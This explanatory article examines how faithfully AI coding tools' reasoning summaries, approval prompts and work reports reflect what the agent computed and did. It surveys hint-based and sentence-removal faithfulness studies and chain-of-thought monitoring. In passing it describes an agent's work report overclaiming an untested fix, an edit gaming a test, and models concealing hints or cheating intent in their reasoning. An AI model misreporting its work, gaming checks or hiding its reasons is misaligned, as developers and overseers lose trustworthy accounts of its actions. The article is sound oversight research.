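# Faithfulness of displayed reasoning and action summaries in AI coding tools

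## What a coding agent does and what its user sees

A coding agent is a language model that works on a software task by repeatedly reading files, editing them and running commands. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. A developer types a request in ordinary language and the agent works on it, sometimes for hours, while the tool displays passages of reasoning, progress notes, requests for permission and, at the end, an account of what the agent did. A developer who does not check every changed file and command knows the work mainly through this text. Researchers who study faithfulness examine whether such text is accurate. The term comes from earlier work on explaining the predictions of language-processing models and applies, with some adjustment, to everything a coding tool displays.

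What appears on the screen comes from several sources. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* points out that a language model on its own can only generate text. To act, it needs a harness, the ordinary program around the model that carries out its tool calls, asks for permission and draws the screen. A tool call is the model's structured request for one action, such as editing a named file with given text. Strictly speaking, Claude Code and Codex are harnesses, and the models inside them have their own names.

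### One task, from request to report

Suppose a web service has a login test that passes when the service has just started but fails after an hour. A developer asks the agent to find out why the test fails and fix it. This task is a variant of one in Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for programmers who build on the company's models.

The harness sends the model much more than the developer's request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex puts general instructions, a list of available tools, the agent's permissions and the current working directory before the developer's words. Codex also includes project notes that the team keeps for agents. Any of this material can influence the result, and the developer may have forgotten that some of it exists.

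The model then generates its raw reasoning, also known as its chain of thought, which is the full text it produces before it answers or acts. In this case it might write that login tokens (the strings that prove a user has signed in) often last an hour, that perhaps nothing renews the token, and that it should read a file named auth.py. Vendors of hosted tools generally show a reasoning summary, a shorter text made from the raw reasoning and displayed in its place. On Anthropic's service, a different model writes that summary. The harness also receives an encrypted copy of the raw reasoning, which it cannot read but stores and sends back with the next request.

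After reasoning, the model requests tool calls, such as running the login test or reading auth.py. The harness executes them, adds their output to the conversation and queries the model again. Bolin calls this cycle the agent loop. It ends when the model produces a message for the user without requesting another tool call.

Here the file shows that the code for retrying a failed login never renews an expired token. Before its next tool call, the model may write a short progress update for the user. In Anthropic's example, part of this update reads "Editing auth.py to add the refresh call." The tool call that follows has two fields, a path and a content, and the tool's definition states that it replaces the contents of the file. The call therefore contains a complete new text for auth.py, and the update is accurate only if the rest of the file is unchanged.

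Before the call runs, Claude Code checks it against the developer's permission rules, starting with those that deny, then those that require approval, then those that allow. Anthropic stresses that the harness enforces these rules and that instructions to the model cannot change them. In Manual mode, the harness then shows an approval prompt, a dialog asking a person to allow or refuse the action. Codex also requests approval, and Chen (2026) explains in *Unlocking the Codex harness* that the request pauses the work until the developer's editor or terminal returns "allow" or "deny". After a refusal in Claude Code, the model receives a rejection message as the result of its call and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

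The developer allows the edit. The harness saves a copy of the old file, writes the new one and returns the result to the model. The model outputs a call to run the login test again, and the test passes. The model then writes its work report. This is the agent's own account of what it did and achieved, and it is usually the agent's last message. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a typical example from a similar task: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

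While the agent works, the harness records the model's tool calls and their results in an action log. Claude Code writes this log to a plain text file on the developer's machine.

| Step | What the harness records | What the developer sees | Who wrote the visible text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The developer's words and the added context | The developer's words | The developer |
| Raw reasoning | An encrypted copy, with any summary | A reasoning summary, or nothing | A second model (on Anthropic's service) |
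| Progress update | The note, in encrypted and shortened form | A sentence or two, or nothing | The working model, in a shortened version |
| Tool call | Tool name, path, full new text of auth.py | A line naming the action and the file | The harness, from the model's request |
| Permission check | The outcome; a refusal becomes the call's result | An approval prompt, in Manual mode | The harness, from the model's request |
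| Execution and result | The result that went back to the model | The changed lines | The harness |
| Next step: the test again | A new call and its output | The command and its output | The harness and the test program |
| Work report | The message | The message | The working model |

The action log is the best available standard for judging the other texts because the harness compiles it from events and the model does not write it. However, when the agent runs a script, the log records only the command and the script's printed output. If the script rewrites a settings file without printing anything, the log does not show that change. Claude Code's undo function has a related gap because, according to Anthropic, rewinding a session does not reverse a shell command's changes to a file unless the agent had already used its editing tools on that file.

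### Faithfulness and its neighbours

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that prediction. An explanation that is convincing but wrong may be the worst case, since the judge will rely on reasons the model never used. They therefore argue that human opinion cannot measure faithfulness, because a reader who approves of an explanation has judged only how it sounds. A developer who finds the summary of the auth.py reasoning sensible has shown that it is plausible, but not that it reflects how the model actually reasoned.

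For coding tools, the definition of faithfulness must also cover actions: a text is faithful if it correctly represents the process or action it describes. Readers can check accounts of actions much more easily than accounts of reasoning, because anyone with the action log can see whether the agent ran the login test, while no file records the model's real reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about human judgement therefore applies fully to reasoning text but much less to work reports.

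They also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They would prefer to ask whether explanations are faithful enough to be useful for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input.

Completeness concerns what a text leaves out. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give it a mathematical form for written reasoning. Let P be the prompt, C the reasoning and A the answer, which in a coding task is the edit. The reasoning is complete when

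I(P; A | C) ≈ 0,

that is, when someone who has read C learns almost nothing more about A by also reading P. Suppose the project notes mention that the team judges agents by the login test alone, and that this remark pushes the model towards an edit that satisfies the test without repairing the login. If the reasoning never mentions the remark, a reader who knows about it will predict the edit better than a reader who has only the reasoning. The quantity is then well above zero.

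Jia and colleagues add two conditions. Reasoning is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer (the entropy H(A | C) is low), and necessary if changing the reasoning would change the answer. They call reasoning faithful only if it meets all three conditions, which is a stricter standard than Jacovi and Goldberg's view of faithfulness as a matter of degree. In practice the two standards agree on the most important cases. Reasoning that omits the consideration that decided the edit misrepresents the process and is unfaithful by either definition. If a summary only leaves out a dead end, it is incomplete but probably harmless.

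Monitorability is how well an observer can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning text, even if that text is incomplete. It depends on the observer as well as the text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour as monitorable for a given class of monitors when a monitor in that class detects it more accurately than a baseline on new cases. The monitor is often another model. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), the monitor predicts a specified property of an agent's action, such as whether it might be harmful. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests faithfulness and monitorability separately. It tests faithfulness by checking whether the reasoning helps an observer predict the model's answer to a related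 question, and monitorability by checking whether an outside monitor can detect properties of the model's behaviour from the reasoning.

Reasoning can therefore be useful to a monitor even when it falls well short of a full account. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* to defend reading it. If the raw reasoning about auth.py includes a remark that switching off the expiry check during tests would be simplest, a monitor can flag the edit, whatever else the text omits. An accurate account can also be of little help, for example when it describes a subtle token bug and the monitor cannot follow the code.

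### Four comparisons

Li and colleagues arrange what an overseer might examine by its distance from the model's computation: the internal activity itself, the raw reasoning, a processed version such as a provider's summary, and the explanation in an interface or report. Each step outwards can lose information or add distortion. For an agent, they note, the chain extends to actions and to the monitoring of actions. In a coding tool this leaves four pairs to compare:

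- the model's internal computation and its raw reasoning
- the raw reasoning and the summary on the screen
- the action the model requested and the approval prompt
- the actions the agent took and its work report

A match in one pair is little evidence of a match in the others, as a few versions of the auth.py task show. In one version, an old comment in the file identifies the retry code as the cause of the problem, and the model settles on the retry code because of the comment. Its raw reasoning is unfaithful to the computation because it presents the conclusion as the result of tracing the program line by line. The summary may still be accurate, the prompt may show exactly the lines that change, and the final list of actions may be correct. The developer then knows what happened to the file but has too much confidence in the diagnosis, which will be a problem if the comment was out of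 date.

Now suppose the raw reasoning is candid and hesitant. The model considers a fault in the server's clock, cannot rule it out, and tries the token first because that is easier to check. The summary states that the retry code fails to renew the token. Li and colleagues cite the removal of hedging and backtracking as an example of how summarising can change a trace. The approval prompt and the work report can still be correct in every detail, but the developer cannot tell that the agent was guessing.

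An approval prompt can mislead even when the reasoning and its summary are sound. Suppose both mention two changes, adding a call that renews the token and extending the token's lifetime from an hour to thirty days. The approval dialog mentions only the renewal and shows only the top of the new file. A developer who reads the dialog but skips the summary unknowingly approves the longer lifetime, which weakens the security of every account. The work report may list both changes, but only after the file has been written.

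The last pair is easy to get wrong with this bug because the failure takes an hour to appear. After making an edit that the prompt displayed correctly, the agent restarts the service and runs the login test once, and the test passes within seconds. The agent then writes in its work report that logins now last past the hour, which nothing in the action log supports. If it had reported only that the login test passed, the report would have been faithful, because faithfulness requires a match with the log, not a working fix. The developer would still have a fix that hadn't been tested past the hour.

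The way models are trained gives some reason to expect their raw reasoning to differ from their work reports. Korbak and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, typically does not grade the reasoning directly, so the reasoning may contain things that training penalises in the output, such as an intention to cheat. A work report is part of the output, so it is under direct pressure to look helpful.

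The four comparisons also need very different evidence. Testing raw reasoning against computation requires experiments that alter the model's input or examine its internal activity. Testing a summary against the raw reasoning requires both texts, and with a hosted model, normally only the provider has both. The approval prompt and the work report are far easier to check, because the harness already records the tool calls and their results, which a developer can read in a text editor.

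The approval prompt matters most for file writes. Writing to auth.py, unlike reading it, changes code that the service will run and that the agent will rely on in its next steps. A developer who selects "Yes" agrees to the change as they understood it from the dialog, but the harness carries out the actual call. If the dialog names the wrong file or hides part of the new text, the developer has authorised something they never considered. For standing permissions, Anthropic states that a Claude Code prompt includes an option such as "don't ask again" only when it can show everything the option would allow.

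Many file writes now go ahead without a dialog. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes an auto mode in which a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the developer's place. Current versions of Claude Code start terminal and VS Code sessions in this mode by default. The developer then learns of the edit to auth.py from the progress updates, the changed lines or the work report. The developer can undo the edit using the saved copy of the old file, but only if one of those displays gives them a reason to look.

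## How the reasoning shown on screen is produced

A reasoning summary is often the first account of the work a developer sees, because it can appear before the agent changes any file. It is also the hardest display to check, because with a hosted model the harness never has a readable copy of the reasoning being summarized.

### Anthropic: a second model and an encrypted copy

As in the login task, a second model summarises the working model's raw reasoning. Anthropic's API, the interface through which other programs send requests to its models, sends this summary in pieces as it becomes available. The working model never receives the summary, so it cannot correct the summarising model's mistakes, and those mistakes cannot affect the edit to auth.py.

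The encrypted copy of the raw reasoning is in the "signature" field of each reasoning block. The harness must return the block unchanged with the result of a tool call. Anthropic's server then decrypts the signature and gives the model the original reasoning again. On recent models, reasoning from earlier turns also stays in the conversation by default, so a remark in the reasoning at the start of a session can influence an edit much later, even though nobody using the tool has read it.

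The "display" setting controls the readable part of the block. With "summarized", the API returns the summary. With "omitted", it returns an empty text field beside the signature. A newer value, "updates", keeps the reasoning empty and returns only the progress updates. No value returns the raw reasoning. Anthropic warns that on several recent models, asking the model to write out its reasoning in its answer may end in a refusal, which the API labels "reasoning_extraction".

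The default has changed between models. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models return a summary unless the programmer asks for none, and its first few lines are more detailed than the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Claude Mythos Preview and all models from Claude 5 onwards return empty text unless the programmer asks for a summary. If a team has never set this option and replaces Opus 4.6 with Opus 5.5 in its own tool, the tool will stop receiving summaries.

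Empty text can have other causes. Anthropic sometimes withholds part of the reasoning for safety, and the API then returns a "redacted_thinking" block, which contains only encrypted data. The model may also skip its reasoning when a request is easy, in which case the response has no reasoning block. A developer who sees no reasoning on the screen usually can't tell which of these happened, although a harness can by checking the blocks.

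Providers charge by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Anthropic charges for all the reasoning tokens that the working model generates, not for those in the summary, so the bill includes more tokens than a developer could count on the screen. Under "omitted", the developer pays the same amount and sees none of the reasoning text.

### OpenAI, Google and open-weight models

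OpenAI's arrangement is similar. OpenAI says in its current guide for programmers that the API does not return the text of the reasoning, which can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. The program receives a count of these tokens and, if OpenAI is not storing the conversation, an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back with later requests.

OpenAI's API returns a summary of the model's reasoning only if the programmer requests one, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* in June 2026. The programmer can set the level to "concise", "detailed" or "auto", and "auto" selects the most detailed summary that the model supports. OpenAI may require the programmer's organisation to verify its identity before providing summaries for its latest models.

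In a sample published by OpenAI, the model is asked for the capital of France and answers with a single sentence naming Paris. The reasoning summary, written in the first person, mentions the city's history, art and culture and the idea of adding "just a hint of that charm" to the answer, but none of this appears there. The raw reasoning may have contained the idea and dropped it, or the summary may have embellished a much shorter thought. A reader who has only the summary cannot tell which, and the first person makes it easy to forget that the text is a summary.

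OpenAI's API does not always return a reasoning summary when one is requested. In 2025, users of the o3 model reported missing summaries in a forum thread, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*. OpenAI staff replied that summaries were missing more often in long conversations and when the model made tool calls before its final text, as happens in most coding sessions. They rolled back the change that caused the problem, but at least one user still saw it afterward. In spring 2026, the "concise" setting began to return empty summaries on three GPT-5 models, while "auto" and "detailed" still worked, according to *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*.

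*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested OpenAI models on European Court of Human Rights cases under three prompt settings and found that the reasoning summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases. The models still used about 1,700 to 3,500 billed tokens on reasoning, at least as many as on the visible answers. The setting with the fewest empty summaries also produced the most reasoning. The study did not score the summaries, on the grounds that a compressed and possibly unfaithful digest offered nothing reliable to score. The study covered legal analysis, so the percentages may not apply to coding.

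Google calls its version thought summaries and describes them as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, they are off by default in the API, and every block of reasoning contains an encrypted signature whether or not it has a summary. The summary can be empty because the programmer disabled it, the model reasoned too little, or the reasoning took the form of an image. Google charges for the full reasoning. In one of its examples, the model generates 297 reasoning tokens and 171 output tokens.

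Open-weight models are different because anyone can download and run them. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, for example, write their raw reasoning to a separate channel that the person running the model can read. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) nevertheless advises developers of chat products to show users a summary instead of the raw reasoning. According to the guide, OpenAI's own products use a summarising model that also blocks harmful content. A passage may therefore be missing from a summary because the summariser blocked it.

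| Model | Readable reasoning by default in the API | The most a user can obtain | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude 5 and later | None | A summary | Encrypted signature |
| OpenAI, hosted models | None | A summary, at a chosen level | Encrypted, or kept by OpenAI |
| Google, Gemini | None | A summary | Encrypted signature |
| gpt-oss on one's own machine | Raw reasoning | Raw reasoning | Plain text |

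### What the coding tools request

A coding tool sets these options itself, so its users may see more or less than the API default. Codex normally requests summaries. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* gives "auto" as the default level, and OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* explains that a developer can choose another level or turn summaries off. A more recent Chinese edition of the sample file, *示例配置*, lists two more switches, both off by default. One hides reasoning from the output, and the other shows raw reasoning "when available". Raw reasoning is never available from OpenAI's hosted models, so the second switch is useful mainly with an open-weight model, which Codex can also run.

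The most detailed account of Claude Code's displayed reasoning comes from Patrick McCanna, a developer who uses it. In mid-2026, he looked for the model's reasoning in the session files that Claude Code saves to disk. *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* reports that he found a signature about 600 characters long, with no text beside it. Pressing Ctrl+O during a session did display some reasoning, which he identified as a summary. Claude Code apparently showed a summary that it did not save, although McCanna does not explain the difference. Anyone who reviews the session afterwards can therefore see the edit to auth.py and the test run in the action log, but no readable reason for either.

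McCanna also reports that customers can get the full text through an enterprise agreement. Anthropic's current documentation doesn't mention this option and says the raw reasoning is unavailable under every display setting.

Google's Gemini API returns thought summaries only when a program requests them. Users of a coding tool built on Gemini can therefore see these summaries only if the tool's maker has chosen to request them.

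### From full text to headings

Developers used to see much more of the model's reasoning. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it showed the reasoning in full. With Claude 4 that May, it introduced a smaller model to condense long reasoning, but estimated that only about 5% of cases needed this and the rest were short enough to show in full. Anthropic described Claude Sonnet 4.5 in much the same way that autumn. According to its current documentation, any reasoning text a developer sees is now a summary, even when the reasoning is short, and recent models show no reasoning text by default.

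In 2025, developers who read Claude's displayed reasoning were mostly reading the original text. The text now shown in the same place is not written by the model that did the reasoning. Evidence about the old display's reliability therefore has little bearing on the new one, even if the style is the same.

Google's AI Studio, a website for trying out Gemini models, displayed raw reasoning until the company's developer conference in May 2025, when Google replaced it with summaries. OpenAI's API, as one forum user pointed out, had only ever offered summaries.

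On 8 July 2026, a user reported that Codex was displaying an empty HTML comment, a piece of web-page code with no content, where the reasoning summaries should have been. Hyrax's *Codex Encrypted Sub-Agent Prompts* (2026) follows the report through Codex's public issue tracker. One contributor searched 3,467 saved session files and found the placeholder in 194 of them, across four models and two versions of Codex. The placeholder was already in the data arriving from OpenAI, and two other harnesses that connected to the same service, Pi and OpenCode, received it too. The fault was therefore on OpenAI's servers, not in Codex itself.

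An OpenAI engineer closed the report on 13 July, explaining that the placeholders were unintentional and that a fix was in place. The placeholders disappeared, but a user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries* found that the detailed text had not returned, and ran a comparison to show it.

The user sent GPT-5.6 Luna the same puzzle, finding one counterfeit coin among twelve in three weighings, through Codex's service and through the paid API. Both times the user requested high effort and a "detailed" summary. Codex's service returned five different headings, such as "Designing 12-coin weighing strategy", with no text under them, while the API returned whole paragraphs. The summary arrived in 19 fragments through Codex's service and 365 through the API. The answers were similar in length, at 665 and 711 fragments respectively.

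The comparison used only one run by each route, and the requests were not identical. The request to Codex's service included a new option for delivering summaries, which Codex had introduced shortly before the problem began. The comparison cannot show whether that option, the type of account or a deliberate policy made the difference. But a developer who selected "detailed", a level that OpenAI lists in Codex's settings, could receive only headings.

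Headings leave out much of the reasoning. "Analyzing second weighing outcomes" names a topic but makes no claim about the coins that a reader could check. In the login task, the equivalent would be "Investigating token expiry", which would fit a correct diagnosis, a mistaken one and a guess equally well.

Hyrax sells automated code review, so it has an interest in presenting the reasoning display as unreliable. In its blog post, Hyrax describes the episode as part of a general retreat by vendors, but acknowledges that in mid-July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the detail was missing because of a policy or an incomplete repair. Either way, the display had changed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model's reasoning, and neither the developers nor the makers of the other harnesses had a say in the change.

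### The case for and against hiding the text

Anthropic says it shows summaries because they keep the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse". In its advice on gpt-oss, OpenAI says that raw reasoning may contain harmful material that the final answer leaves out, and may repeat private instructions a company has given the model. The second risk applies directly to coding tools, because their harnesses put a great deal of text before the developer's request.

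Speed is another reason, but only for the "omitted" setting. When a program doesn't display the reasoning, Anthropic's server can skip sending it, so the answer starts to appear sooner. The model still reasons for just as long, and the cost is the same.

Many users suspect a commercial motive. A competitor could collect large amounts of raw reasoning and train its own model on it, a technique known as distillation. One participant in *Massive Regression*, the thread on Google's forum that followed the change to AI Studio, thought preventing this was probably the main reason. Google's reply in the thread did not mention distillation, but a summary would provide some protection because it leaves out most of the steps a competitor would want to copy.

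Another argument for hiding the raw reasoning is safety. A company that shows a model's reasoning to customers has a motive to train that reasoning to be polite and presentable, which could teach the model to leave out remarks that a monitor needs. The provider can still monitor the hidden text, but customers who want to monitor their own agents can use only the summaries.

Some of the users who objected in the Google thread said they had used the raw text to find where the model misunderstood a prompt, so that they could rewrite the prompt. Others read the text as it appeared and stepped in before the model had used thousands of tokens on the wrong problem. One said it helped them manage long conversations by showing which stretches of reasoning were failed attempts and could be deleted. The same user pointed out that without the text, nobody outside Google could check the number of tokens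 on the bill. A Google representative responded by asking users what they needed raw thoughts for.

Several participants also trusted the raw reasoning more than the answers. They said the model would note in its reasoning that the user was mistaken, then politely avoid the subject in its reply. They complained that the summaries removed this candour. McCanna objects that a company relying on Claude Code should not promise anyone an audit trail of the agent's reasons, because the files on the company's own machines do not contain them.

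These comments come from people annoyed enough to post, and they do not show how often raw reasoning helped anyone. The objections about debugging and early correction are still strong, because they hold even if the raw text is a poor guide to the computation behind it. If the raw reasoning about auth.py refers throughout to the wrong login service, the developer can spot the mistake and stop the agent, but a summary that mentions only "the login service" would hide it. The objection about trust, however, assumes that the raw text reveals what the model actually took into account, which is an open question even for someone who has all of the text.

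### How closely a summary follows its source

A summary has to leave things out, so its length alone does not show whether it is a good one. A more informative test breaks both texts into separate claims and compares them. Two measures describe the result:

precision = summary claims found in the raw reasoning ÷ all claims in the summary

recall = raw-reasoning claims kept in the summary ÷ all claims in the raw reasoning

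A summary has low precision if it adds things the model never wrote, and low recall if it leaves out much of the original. Suppose the raw reasoning about the login failure contains ten claims and two summarising models each keep four.

| Claim in the raw reasoning | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The test passes just after the service starts | – | – |
| 2. The test fails after an hour | Kept | – |
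| 3. Login tokens last an hour | Kept | – |
| 4. The retry code reuses the old token | Kept | Kept |
| 5. The old token may be the cause of the failure | – | – |
| 6. A drifting server clock would cause the same failure | – | Kept |
| 7. Nothing so far rules out the clock | – | Kept |
| 8. The token is quicker to check than the clock | – | – |
| 9. A refresh call in the retry code would renew the token | Kept | Kept |
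| 10. Only a run longer than an hour can confirm the fix | – | – |

Neither summary adds anything, so both have 100% precision (4/4), and both have 40% recall (4/10). Every statement in Summary A is accurate, but it leaves out another possible cause. This omission is serious because the summary reads like a finished diagnosis, so the developer will probably allow the edit and move on. Summary B mentions that cause, which gives the developer a reason to check the server's clock first.

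One solution is to calculate recall separately for claims that should make a reader hesitate, which in this example are claims 6, 7 and 10. Summary A keeps none of them and Summary B keeps two. Recall could also be calculated separately for claims about risky actions or departures from the developer's instructions. Someone has to decide in advance which claims belong in each group, and that decision will affect the result, but a single recall figure gives the server clock no more weight than the fact that the test passes at startup.

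Matching claims also means checking how certain they are. Suppose Summary A had a fifth claim, that the old token is the cause of the failure, when according to the raw reasoning it only may be. If the person or program matching the claims ignores the word "may", precision stays at 100%. If a firm statement does not count as a match for a tentative one, precision falls to 4/5, or 80%. Summarising is known to be a process that can remove doubt, so a test that ignores differences in certainty would miss a large part of what it is supposed to find.

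With an open-weight model, anyone can carry out the whole procedure. A researcher could run gpt-oss on a set of coding tasks, save the raw reasoning, and have another model summarise it. OpenAI's response format for gpt-oss can hold the raw reasoning alongside a summary, so storing the pairs is simple. A third model could then split the texts into claims and match them, with people checking a sample of its decisions. The results would apply only to the summarising model and instructions that the researcher chose, not to the summaries in Claude Code or Codex, which may be produced with quite different ones.

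Research on ordinary documents gives some reason for caution about language models' summaries. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human-written summaries in pairs with those of five models, and the human summaries had an average win rate of 0.68 for faithfulness. Having the models list a document's main claims before writing reduced this only slightly, to 0.65. The paper also tried having the models revise their own drafts, and suggests that revision tended to remove content the model considered uncertain. That may be a sensible way to save space when summarising a report or a news article, but the uncertain content may be what a developer most needs from a summary of reasoning about a bug. Unlike most documents, reasoning also contains false starts and reversals, so a summariser has to work out which of several conflicting statements the model ended up with.

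There is very little direct evidence about hosted models. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas of the reasoning, but gives no measurements to support that statement there. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that the hidden reasoning was more detailed than the displayed summaries, but this doesn't establish the summaries' precision or recall. The extra detail may have been mostly repetition, in which case the summaries could still contain every important point, or it may have included doubts that the summaries left out entirely. Providers could measure precision and recall for their own products, because they have both the reasoning and the summary for every request they summarize.

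## Tests of whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

No text records the computation behind a model's raw reasoning, so researchers have to test by experiment whether the reasoning matches the computation. Some add something to the prompt to influence the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Others alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Most of these tests need only a model's inputs and outputs. Most of the published results come from exam questions rather than coding.

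### Planting a hint

In a hint test, the model answers a multiple-choice question twice, once as written and once with a cue that favours one option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model chooses C the first time and A the second, the cue probably caused the switch, so a faithful account of the second answer should mention the professor. The researcher keeps only the cases where the answer switched to the cued option and counts how often the reasoning acknowledges the cue.

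Models also change their answers by chance. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, whose *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) set the pattern for later hint tests, corrected for this. Let n be the number of options, p the share of questions on which the model moves to the hinted option, and q the share on which it moves to some other option. If chance moves are spread evenly, each of the n − 2 other options attracts q/(n − 2) of them, and so does the hinted option. The fraction of moves to the hinted option that the hint really caused is then

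α = 1 − q / [(n − 2) p]

and the corrected score is r/α, with a maximum of 1, where r is the share of switched cases whose reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and never chooses the hinted option at first. With the hint added, 200 answers move to the hinted option and 60 move to one of the two remaining options. So p = 0.20, q = 0.06 and α = 1 − 0.06/(2 × 0.20) = 0.85. About 30 of the 200 switches were due to chance and 170 to the hint. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 68 of the 200 cases, the raw score is 34% and the corrected score is 0.34/0.85, or 40%. The correction depends on chance moves being spread evenly across the three options the model didn't first choose. When the hint is right, a second attempt may well reach the same answer unaided, and the test then counts reasoning that honestly omits the hint as unfaithful.

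*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in the Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning. A model that learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

Those figures describe two models from early 2025. Young repeated the test on twelve open-weight models from nine families, using 498 questions from two standard sets, one covering 57 academic subjects and the other graduate-level science. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its score better than its size did. For example, OLMo-3.1-32B and QwQ-32B both have 32 billion parameters but scored 81.0% and 56.3%,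 respectively.

DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies. It scored 39% in Anthropic's and 74.8% in Young's, and an alternative scoring method raised Young's figure to 94.8%. The prompts and model versions differed between the studies, but the two higher figures come from exactly the same texts. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, traced the difference to the definition of acknowledgement by scoring 10,276 switched cases in three ways:

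- A list of 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", gave an overall rate of 74.4%.
- The same list, backed by a panel of three language models for cases the patterns missed, gave 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7%.

The patterns detect whether the reasoning mentions the hint, whereas the Sonnet judge checked whether the reasoning depended on it. Reasoning that notes the professor's opinion and then argues independently for A passes the first test but may fail the second. On these sycophancy hints, the panel method and the Sonnet judge disagreed in 885 of 2,034 cases. In 883 of those, the panel method passed the reasoning and the Sonnet judge failed it.

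| Hint | What the prompt contains | Patterns and panel | Sonnet judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | An expert's opinion that one option is right | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Consistency | An earlier answer, apparently the model's own | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | A data field that lists the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Grader | Marking code that reveals the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Unethical | The answer, described as obtained without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

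The scoring method also changed the models' ranking. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the panel method (98.9%) and seventh under the Sonnet judge (68.3%). A single faithfulness percentage is therefore not very informative without the scoring instructions, and comparing percentages across studies is even less so. The low score for consistency hints is more robust, because they scored lowest under the Sonnet judge and second lowest under the panel method. Models seem to be poor at reporting that they are sticking to an earlier answer, which is common in long coding sessions.

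In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young also compared the reasoning with the answer that followed it. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases where a model switched its answer because of a hint, the reasoning contained words related to the hint but the visible answer did not. The reverse occurred in 0.5% of cases, and in 11.8% neither text mentioned the hint. Young describes the models as suppressing what they know, but brevity could explain much of the gap, since answers to exam questions are short and nobody had asked for sources. Either way, someone who reads only the answer misses the hint's effect in more than half of these cases.

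A planted hint is an artificial influence that researchers use because they can control it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that reasoning can also be unfaithful on ordinary prompts with no planted hint.

### Altering the reasoning

A hint test can show that a model's written reasoning leaves something out, but not whether the model used what it wrote. To test that, a researcher has to change the reasoning and let the model answer again. Young credits Lanham and colleagues (2023) with an early set of such experiments on Claude models.

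One method is to cut the reasoning short. If the model gives the same answer after reading only the first third of its reasoning, the rest probably did not determine the answer. Another is to insert an error, such as by changing "tokens last an hour" to "tokens last a day" in the login task. If the model's code edit stays the same, the model could have ignored the sentence or noticed the mistake and corrected it, so the researcher also has to read what the model wrote next. A third method is to paraphrase the reasoning without changing its meaning, which tests whether the model was relying on information hidden in the exact wording. If the answer stays the same, it was not. Lanham and colleagues found that how much the reasoning influenced the answer varied considerably by task.

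Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models on up to six kinds of question. They call the share of removals that change the answer necessity. They also showed the model each sentence alone, and call the share of sentences that reproduce the answer sufficiency. Their score is

necessity × (1 − sufficiency),

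which is high when every step matters and none is enough alone. On school mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 87.5% and a sufficiency of 1.7%, for a score of 0.86. GPT-5.4 had 8.8% and 80.3%, for a score of 0.017. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.005.

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the reasoning of most leading models is largely decorative, but removing single sentences can be a misleading test because good explanations are often redundant. If one sentence about auth.py says that the retry code reuses the old token and another says that a refresh call would renew it, the model can still choose the right edit with either one removed. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems when told to answer directly and 96% when it could reason first, yet removing a single sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding and advise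 trusting such a model's answers but not its explanations. These results could equally mean that the model needed its reasoning as a whole but no single sentence of it.

The high scores may also be misleading. On film reviews, where the only possible answers are "positive" and "negative", a single sentence reproduced o4-mini's answer 1.6% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The model probably often failed to give a usable answer when it saw only a fragment, and the same failure could have inflated its necessity score of 88.3% on that task.

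Their most useful result for coding may be that necessity depended on the task itself. When reviews contained conflicting evidence, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story, necessity rose to between 28% and 35% for three models that had otherwise scored low on reviews. Asking a model to explain why each step was necessary made it write more steps but raised necessity only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

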